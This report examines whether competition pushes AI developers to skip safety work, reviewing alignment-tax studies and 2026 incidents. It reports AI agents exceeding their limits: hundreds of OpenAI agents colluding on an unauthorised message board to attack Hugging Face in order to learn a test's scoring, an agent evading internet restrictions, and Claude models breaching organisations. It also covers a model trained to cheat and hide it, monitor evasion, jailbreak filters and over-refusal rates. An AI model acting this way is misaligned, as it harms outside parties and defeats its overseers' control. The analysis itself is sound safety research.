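Outbreaks of SARS in 2003, pandemic flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014 were all warnings of something worse. In September 2019, a board set up by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank said that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. That year, US officials simulated a flu pandemic that began in China and killed 586,000 Americans, and found that agencies didn't know which of them was in charge. Covid-19 appeared a few months later. The WHO estimates that about 15 million more people than normal died in 2020 and 2021.

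Many governments looked well prepared. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored 195 countries on measures such as their laboratories, plans and health systems. The United States came first, Britain second and New Zealand 35th. Over the next two years, the United States had about 900,000 more deaths than normal, while New Zealand had fewer than normal.

A 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* found that people's trust in their government and in each other predicted infection rates, but the index scores did not. A later analysis, by a team that included people who had helped to build the index, adjusted for uncounted deaths and the age of each population. It found that high-scoring countries had fewer excess deaths, with the United States as a conspicuous exception. The index probably measured something useful, but it didn't measure whether leaders would use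 the capacity they had.

South Korea learned more from a smaller failure. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, killed 38 people there, partly because hospitals were slow to identify cases. The government then changed the law so that it could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. In 2020 it approved a Covid-19 test about two weeks after the country's first case. The MERS outbreak led South Korea to prepare for a larger one, as a warning should, but most countries had not had a MERS outbreak and did not learn from South Korea's.

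Vaccine developers moved fastest. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain approved a vaccine less than eleven months later. The previous record, for mumps, was about four years. Research on SARS and MERS had already shown which protein to target, and governments ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Companies also raced each other, which probably helped because regulators still required large trials. But adoption took much longer, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

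In December 2021, the WHO's members decided to negotiate a treaty to handle the next pandemic better. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but without an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines companies make from them. Countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until they finish the annex, according to a statement in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). They missed their May 2026 deadline. After a ninth round of talks in November, they were aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

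The dispute is between rich countries, which want users to have anonymous access to genetic data, and poorer countries, which fear sharing their data with no guarantee of getting the resulting vaccines (Hindustan Times, *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*). In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, written for the advocacy group Third World Network, Ramakrishnan (2026) reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush given the stakes. They may be right that a bad annex would be worse than a late one, but the agreement will have no effect in the meantime.

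Before 2020, competition had little to do with the delay. No government gained much on its rivals by failing to buy masks. Short political terms explain the delay better. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, although a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Competition became the main problem once the pandemic began, when some 80 countries and territories restricted exports of medical goods and rich countries bought up the first vaccines. Competition is also the main obstacle to the annex, even though nobody disputes that another pandemic will come.

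### Two warnings that people acted on

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed the science and lobbied against controls. In May 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs caused the loss.

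The 1987 treaty required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs. As the evidence and the substitutes improved, governments tightened it, and rich countries stopped almost all production by 1996. Every country eventually joined. In 2018, scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell. The ozone layer over Antarctica should recover by about 2066.

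The year-2000 problem came from programs that stored years as two digits, so a computer might treat 2000 as 1900. Programmers had known about it since at least the 1970s, but managers expected someone to replace the old software before it mattered. Serious work began only in the mid-1990s. Organisations worldwide then spent roughly $300 billion or more, and little went wrong on the day. One of the worse failures was in Sheffield, where a hospital computer miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

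Italy and Russia spent far less and also had few serious failures, but they relied less on computers and could install corrected software that others had paid for. Some people concluded from their experience that the danger had been exaggerated. Some of the money was probably wasted, but it's hard to say how much, because there would have been few failures whether the repairs worked or were unnecessary.

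Disbelief and tight budgets explain most of the delay in this case. Competition added to it because companies feared that disclosing their faults would help rivals or be used against them in court. In 1998 Congress gave them limited legal protection for sharing what they knew, including a temporary exemption from competition law. A similar exemption could shorten the diagnosis stage for AI developers.

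### Why those repairs came in time

| | Climate change | Pandemics | Ozone layer | Year 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the repair | High until recently | Modest for preparation | Low | High, but lower than the cost of failing |
| Who had to act | Most industries and households | Every government | A few chemical companies at first | Each organisation, for itself |
| Deadline | None from nature | Unknown | Set by the treaty | 1 January 2000 |
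| Visible harm before action | Gradual and hard to attribute | Occasional and soon forgotten | A hole over Antarctica | Date errors that anyone could reproduce |
| Main causes of delay | Lobbying, disbelief, changes of government, some free-riding | Short political terms, then rivalry over vaccines | Lobbying and scientific doubt | Disbelief and postponed spending |

The cost of substitutes probably mattered most for ozone. In 1986 DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, said it could develop alternatives within about five years if regulation created a market for them. Regulation was then no longer purely a threat to DuPont, because it could sell the replacements.

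Cheap substitutes also made free-riding less attractive. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that, even if no other country joined, cutting CFCs would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it nearly $1.4 trillion in benefits, about 65 times the cost, mostly from fewer skin cancers. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein contrasted this with an estimate for the Kyoto agreement, under which the United States would pay $325 billion for $12 billion in benefits. Both estimates are rough, and more recent work would put the damage from warming much higher, but they explain why the US government led the effort to agree the CFC treaty and rejected Kyoto.

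The ozone treaty was easier to negotiate and enforce because there were few producers. It also banned trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so companies couldn't avoid its rules by moving abroad. But a small number of actors isn't essential, since millions of organisations fixed their software for 2000 without a treaty. Each would have suffered if its own software failed. The fixed date also helped, because managers could postpone the work but couldn't dispute the deadline. These four cases differ in too many ways to show how much each factor contributed.

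### How closely AI resembles each case

AI most resembles the ozone case in having few producers, with only a handful of frontier developers. But CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, so the company could give them up. OpenAI and Anthropic have no other large business, and nobody has invented a safe substitute for AI that does the same work for the same price.

Governments were also discouragingly slow. After the discovery of the ozone hole, they took 28 months to sign the Montreal Protocol and more than ten years to end most production of ozone-depleting chemicals in rich countries. In the 36-month slow takeoff of the earlier worked example, they could have signed the treaty but not carried it out.

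With both climate change and AI, companies earn money now from a product whose worst effects would fall largely on other people later. But late action on climate still helps. UNEP estimates that five more years of current emissions raise peak warming by about 0.1°C, so people can keep reducing the damage after they miss a target. Late action couldn't reverse an irreversible AI failure.

Like a pandemic, an AI catastrophe has no known date, and smaller failures may come first. The 2019 rankings are a reason to be wary of judging an AI developer by its published safety plans. Vaccines are the most hopeful precedent because they show that earlier research can cut a correction loop from years to months. But vaccine developers had a clear test of success, whether fewer vaccinated people fell ill, while alignment researchers have no such test for a model that might deceive them.

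Engineers making the year-2000 repairs had an even better test, because they could set a computer's clock forward and see what broke. AI developers can't run a similar test to see how a model will act once it is able to overpower them.

Exxon and the CFC manufacturers cast doubt on the danger of their products, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have warned about theirs. In May 2023 they signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their warning should be harder to dismiss, since companies rarely exaggerate the harm their products do. Some people suspect these companies of doing so, to make their models sound powerful or to bring in rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Trump has dismissed the danger anyway, much as he did climate change.

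The warnings also affect how to interpret the companies' behaviour. An oil executive in 1990 could tell himself that the science was unsettled. If the signatories meant what they signed, disbelief can't explain why they would release a model before finishing a correction. That makes it more likely that the reason is rivalry, or the belief, which several of them have expressed, that someone less careful would otherwise develop the technology first.

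## Measurements of the alignment tax

Competition gives companies a reason to skip safety work only if that work puts them at a disadvantage. This disadvantage, called the alignment tax, can take four forms: a model may lose some of its abilities, need more computation, refuse harmless requests or be released later. Researchers have measured the first three in recent models, but their figures can't be added together because they used different tests and compared against different unsafe models.

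### When alignment improves the product

GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model in 2020, had learned to continue text from the internet and often ignored what users asked for. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned it into InstructGPT by training it on examples written by contractors and on the contractors' rankings of its answers. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) to the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The alignment tax was therefore negative, since alignment improved the answers more, in the contractors' judgement, than a hundredfold increase in size did.

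InstructGPT at first showed an alignment tax on standard tests, doing worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension and translating French, among other tasks. Ouyang and colleagues then mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into the alignment training, which reduced the losses on every test and turned one into a gain. The model still did worse than GPT-3 on two reading tests and on translation. The two main stages of alignment training used less than 2 per cent as much computation as training GPT-3.

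The training rewarded whatever the contractors liked, so they unsurprisingly liked the result, but new contractors who had supplied none of the training data liked it about as much. A bigger limitation is that customers were already paying for a model that would do what they asked, so a company could want this kind of alignment without caring about safety.

Jensen and colleagues expect a low or negative tax wherever buyers insist on safety, as they do with self-driving cars. But they note that a carmaker still faces a tax when it decides whether the car should drive itself on city streets as well as motorways, because the city version is more useful but costs more to make equally safe.

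### What safety training does to reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained each of three small open reasoning models to refuse harmful requests, using 1,000 examples. The SafeChain set of examples contains long reasoning, while the DirectRefusal set contains a short, fixed line of reasoning followed by a refusal. The table gives each model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and the share of 1,000 harmful requests that it answered harmfully.

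| Model | Measure | Before safety training | After SafeChain | After DirectRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | Correct on GPQA | 58.6% | 51.5% | 35.4% |
| | Harmful answers | 60.4% | 30.8% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek32B | Correct on GPQA | 55.6% | 54.5% | 40.4% |
| | Harmful answers | 50.7% | 42.1% | 6.3% |
| LIMO32B | Correct on GPQA | 49.5% | 41.4% | 34.8% |
| | Harmful answers | 29.5% | 30.5% | 1.2% |

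Safety training with DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it reduced accuracy more than companies would be likely to accept. s1.1-32B's average score on GPQA and two mathematics tests fell from 63 to 32 per cent. Its base model had scored 41 per cent before reasoning training, so the safety training removed more accuracy than the reasoning training had added. SafeChain reduced accuracy less but was much less effective at preventing harmful answers, and LIMO32B lost eight points on GPQA after SafeChain training without becoming any safer.

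*Safety Tax*, by Huang and colleagues, concludes that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety training and reasoning training are done one after the other. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on AI evaluation, warns against assuming that safety always makes a model less useful. That caution seems right, because the method in *Safety Tax* was very crude. The training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips and didn't mix in ordinary reasoning problems to preserve the models' skills, although a similar approach had helped InstructGPT.

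The choice of baseline may also exaggerate the tax. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a gentler training method, defines the safety tax as any drop in reasoning performance relative to the model before safety training. This definition attributes the whole loss in *Safety Tax* to safety, although training on a thousand harmless examples with equally short reasoning might also have taught the models to stop reasoning. Comparing models trained on the harmless examples with those trained on the safety examples would show how much of the loss came from learning to refuse.

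Developers may avoid much of the damage by starting safety training earlier. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic text to the data a model first learns from, and reports only a "marginal effect" on general capabilities. It also predicts that developers will more readily adopt methods that are simple to add and reduce capabilities only slightly. A company in a hurry may instead add safety training at the end, find that it damages the model, and conclude that safety requires a large loss of capability. Competition could both increase the alignment tax and make companies less willing to accept it.

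### Filters against dangerous requests

Anthropic runs separate AI models, called constitutional classifiers, alongside its Claude models to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's own safety training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in tests of the first version, Claude refused more than 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14 per cent without them. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run Claude by 23.7 per cent and led to refusals of an extra 0.38 per cent of real users' requests.

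A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the older design with three successors. The computation column includes only the computation that the classifiers use.

| System | Classifier computation (older design = 100) | Real requests refused | Serious weaknesses found per million attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 0.073% | 19 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 9 |
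| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 28 | 0.036% | 9 |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5 |

The final system saves computation by reusing work Claude has already done. A simple program called a probe reads the model's internal activity during every exchange and sends about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to a larger classifier. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this would add roughly 1 per cent to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. For every $1 billion a company spent on running its models, the first version would add $237 million and the final one about $10 million.

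Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell by 87 per cent, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, but the drop is only about a third if measured from the 0.073 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues found when they tested the older design again. The safety figure for the final system is also based on finding just one serious weakness in 198,000 attacks, and all the researchers worked for Anthropic. Still, the reduction in computing power is large enough that moderate errors wouldn't matter, and it shows that a tax can shrink quickly once engineers have a reason to reduce it.

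An average over all users hides how much the alignment tax affects a few of them. Most people never ask Claude about toxins, but some biologists do so for a living. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how Claude models screened biological sequences, some harmless and some coding for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 38 per cent of the harmless sequences and 83 per cent of the toxins. Claude Opus 4.8 was nearly as strict with toxins, refusing 76 per cent, but it refused only 7 per cent of the harmless sequences, less than a fifth of Sonnet 5's rate. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused no sequences and let every toxin through.

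A biology company might well change supplier if the supplier's filters blocked more than a third of its harmless requests. A supplier whose rivals had weaker filters would therefore have a reason to weaken its own, even though the average user would never notice the difference.

### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Developers can look for misbehaviour in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. This works only if the reasoning is legible and reflects what the model goes on to do. Customers mostly want the answer, so they have little reason to pay for either of these properties.

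In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly. The smaller model's behaviour was easier to predict from its reasoning, but it needed more computation. A company that used the same computation to let the larger model reason for longer would get slightly better results on science, mathematics and coding tests. OpenAI calls this difference the "monitorability tax" and describes it as small. However, it trained each model only once and didn't count the extra time users would wait for an answer.

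Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured a similar trade-off in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They first trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to reason more briefly, which makes it cheaper to run. Another AI model rated how fully and clearly the reasoning explained each answer, from 0 to 4. The average rating on GPQA questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The researchers then trained the model to make its reasoning more informative about its answers.

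| Test | Lost readability recovered | Savings in reasoning length given up |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 56% | 20% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 42% | 18% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 24% | 28% |

If the first training had halved the length of the reasoning, giving up a fifth of the savings would lengthen it to 60 per cent of the original. The company would need about a fifth more computation for reasoning than a rival that kept all the savings, and would recover only about half of the lost readability.

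Anwar and colleagues also tried their method on a small model they had trained to cheat on programming tasks and hide it. The share of correct programs rose from 11 to 49 per cent, and a monitor caught 37 per cent of the remaining cheating, up from 1 per cent. The tax looks strongly negative only because the baseline was a model that nobody would want to sell.

### A delay compared with a lead

None of these studies measures how long safety work delays a release. The training can be quick, but finding out whether it worked takes longer. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing Anthropic's final classifier system, or a little over four weeks of work for ten full-time testers. A company could shorten the testing by hiring more testers, but it can't as easily speed up the diagnosis of a fault that nobody yet understands.

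Whether a delay creates pressure depends on how far ahead the company is. Suppose making a model safe takes six weeks and rivals skip the work. The table compares this six-week delay with several leads, some hypothetical and some from the earlier estimates.

| Lead | Share used by a six-week delay | Six-week delays that fit into the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 6% | 17 |
| Seven months (Chinese models' average lag behind American ones) | 20% | 5 |
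| 161 days (OpenAI's lead in 2025) | 26% | 3 |
| Three months | 46% | 2 |
| Seven weeks (the median for a leading model) | 86% | 1 |

A company with a two-year lead could treat six weeks of work as a minor delay. With a three-month lead, the same work would use up almost half of its advantage, so its managers would have to be fairly sure the danger was real before agreeing to it.

The delay may also grow from one model to the next. If one team tests a finished model while another trains its successor, every release comes six weeks late, but the company falls no further behind. If training the next model has to wait until the same people or chips are free from safety work, the company loses another six weeks each time. A three-month lead would then be gone by the third model. Companies can reduce the pressure by giving safety work its own staff and computing power, although that costs money.

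Lost capability has a similar effect. OpenAI's models gained about one point a month on the Epoch index from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. At that pace, a safeguard that lowered a model's score by two points would put it about two months behind. The capability losses in these studies can't be converted into months this way, because the researchers used narrower tests.

### The tax on much stronger systems

Judging by these measurements, competition gives companies little reason to skip the best current safeguards. A filter that adds 1 per cent to running costs is unlikely to decide which company wins, and a model that follows instructions earns more than one that doesn't. Readable reasoning is more worrying because customers can't easily see its benefits. OpenAI thinks developers may eventually have to pay for it to deploy more capable models safely.

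The argument from competition, however, is mainly about systems that could overpower people, and nobody knows how large the alignment tax would be for such systems. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their work doesn't directly address problems that arise only in superhuman systems. The tax might stay low if the same methods keep working, or it might be enormous if developers had to understand a model's internal workings in detail before they could trust it.

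The rapid fall in the overhead of Anthropic's classifiers is encouraging, but the engineers could check their progress by reading Claude's answers to attacks. Researchers have no equally clear test for a model that might deceive them. Until they have one, they can't measure the alignment tax on much stronger systems, because measuring it requires comparing an unsafe system with one they know to be safe.

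## What AI developers have done under competition

Current safeguards add little to a company's running costs, so a careful AI developer mostly gives up time. From 2024 to early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic became less willing to commit to taking that time. In the second half of 2026, both still paused work after their own AI agents broke into other organisations' computers.

### Shorter tests and weaker promises

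Testers had about six months to examine GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023, but much less time to examine GPT-4o before its release in May 2024. In *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test*, the Washington Post (2024) reported that OpenAI did its tests for catastrophic risks in one week and planned the launch party before anyone knew the results. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, which began the day after the launch. OpenAI admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

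The Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that by April 2025 some testers were getting only a few days with a new model. Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. That is plausible for dangers it already knew how to test for, but automation helps less with faults nobody has thought of. All three newspapers relied largely on anonymous sources.

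The same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the rules it applies to models that could cause severe harm. A new clause lets the company adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. That last condition stops two companies with such clauses from weakening their safeguards indefinitely in response to each other, but one careless competitor could still lead both to weaken theirs.

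Anthropic made a firmer promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes how safety staff warned Amodei in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Amodei delayed the launch, even though rivals were preparing their own models and he was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. After almost a week of tests, the team decided that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the decision painful, although the delay lasted only a few days.

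A year later Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would now continue development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model similarly takes only as much care as its lead allows.

These rules are good evidence that developers consider their rivals when deciding how careful to be, since both companies put it in writing. But a company can weaken a promise without becoming less careful, and a few months later both did more than their new rules seemed to require.

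### From the Hugging Face attack to a shelved model

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of the agents' hacking skills. The aftermath is the best-documented example so far of the AI industry correcting a mistake.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | The attack begins | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible | 9 |
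| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | 38 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their findings | 46 |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest planned training run | 48 |
| 3 September | OpenAI starts releasing GPT-6 Astra | 54 |
| 20 September | Another agent escapes its restrictions | 71 |
| 25 September | By this date, OpenAI has announced a much broader pause | 76 |
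| 28 September | The press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | 79 |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack first and made it public four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Anthropic was even slower with its own failures. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as far back as April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The timing suggests that OpenAI's incident may have prompted Anthropic to look for failures of its own.

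Diagnosis went better than one would expect from the argument about competition. OpenAI let in outside investigators, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been working in isolation, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI also published its own account, so its competitors could learn from the failure. Hugging Face had already told the public about the attack, however, which left OpenAI less choice about whether to disclose it.

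The correction process broke down at the repair stage. OpenAI had paused the training that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), that run restarted on 28 August, two days after the investigators' reports came out. OpenAI began releasing its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, six days later. On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot.

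The new escape did far less harm than the July attack and involved one agent, not hundreds, but an agent had again reached systems it wasn't supposed to reach. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools, and promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

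OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, after the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In this case, competition didn't lead OpenAI to release the model and patch it later.

Eleven weeks after the attack, OpenAI had noticed a failure, diagnosed it and attempted a repair that didn't hold, and it had released a stronger model in the meantime. Competition may not have caused the restart. OpenAI hasn't said that rivals influenced the timing, and engineers often learn that a repair is inadequate only by running the system again. If capable agents are hard to contain, a monopolist might also have needed several attempts. But competition probably gave OpenAI more to lose by waiting between attempts.

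### What competitors did in the meantime

Other companies kept releasing models. On 10 August, three weeks after OpenAI had traced the attack to its agents, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model that anyone can download. At the release, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, urged the United States to lower its barriers to open models, according to the Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (2026). In mid-September he implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed another Muse model over safety and security concerns.

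Google announced its first Gemini 4 model on 30 September, within a week of OpenAI's second pause. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary hostile to calls for regulation. Google says the last one, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick, a Google manager, said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", in which AI models help to build better AI models. The releases aren't evidence of carelessness, since Google may have tested each model thoroughly. But a competitor that stopped for two months would have faced four new Google models when it resumed.

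Competitors only partly matched OpenAI's slowdown, as Gan's model would predict. Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks in August, after its own incidents, and halted hacking tests run by outsiders. But it launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the new escape at OpenAI.

### Amodei's case for pacing

Ten days before that launch, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) had called on the whole industry to slow down. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build AI. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, which had hurt nobody and done little economic damage. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm of agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He urged every frontier developer to act as if the incident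 had happened to them, which, in terms of the argument from competition, meant treating it as a shared warning sign.

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about alignment. He compares this to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By contrast, researchers can learn from current models what works and what goes wrong. He believes that if pacing gained "even an extra year or two" before models became critically capable, it could greatly reduce the danger.

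His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access its employees have, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, with their governments' help. Finally, governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

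In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated 30 November, Amodei (2026) moved from agreements to legislation. He wants a law that requires risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators, and that limits how quickly AI can improve itself. It would also stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had kept up. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants the rules to be compulsory because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public, and a voluntary agreement can't remove that risk, however many companies sign it.

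He still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He defends Anthropic's place in the race by arguing that a responsible company can start what he calls a race to the top, in which competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

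Competition could improve safety in this way, much as it improved English hospitals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting tactic but objects that Anthropic also pulls its rivals into a race to superintelligence. He argues that if Anthropic's best practices still fall far short of what superintelligence requires, the safety benefit does not justify the race. Amodei concedes part of this, saying that staying in front gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the field.

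### Six weeks and fourteen days

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. It would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, with more than 100 to follow, and found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

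Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is a large share of a lead that size, but it is short compared with the 20 months NASA took to make repairs after the Apollo 1 fire.

The other measure applies whenever Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier. For 14 days, the company won't use the new model for research on making future models more capable, but may use it for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

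Critics have focused on how little time the proposal gains. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) apply the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model to the proposal.

| Wait after each new frontier model | Delay to superintelligence | Share of the extra year Amodei hopes for |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's rule) | 37 days | 10% |
| 60 days (lower end of the proposed law) | 126 days | 35% |

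The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström wants the driver to stop; he had thought Amodei was proposing to slow down to 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 is closer.

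The wait has a second purpose that these calculations leave out, which is to give people a chance to find hidden faults in a new model before it helps build its successor and perhaps passes them on. Fourteen days would be enough for some tests, but not to find the dangers that GPT-4's testers found only after two months. A wait of 60 to 90 days might have been enough for those.

### OpenAI's reply and the White House accord

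A few hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. In it, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods improved, but would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future.

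The statement also describes competitive pressure fairly directly. OpenAI says that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. With shared standards, a cautious company would no longer put itself at a disadvantage. OpenAI has an interest in making its sacrifice sound large, but its reasoning matches Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain.

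A shared standard requires a measure of capability that everyone accepts. OpenAI proposes combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text, with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei would leave these matters to a public agency, which seems more workable if the companies don't trust each other.

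On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

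The accord could still help with the first two stages of a correction loop, since an auditor may notice failures that a company has missed or would prefer not to disclose. But it doesn't oblige anyone to stop to fix them. Its auditors may also face the same pressure to be lenient as the garages that tested car emissions.

### How fast Anthropic was moving

Between the two essays, METR published an estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR staff had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing researchers and examining data on unreleased models. They concluded that the models' abilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in computing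 power wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

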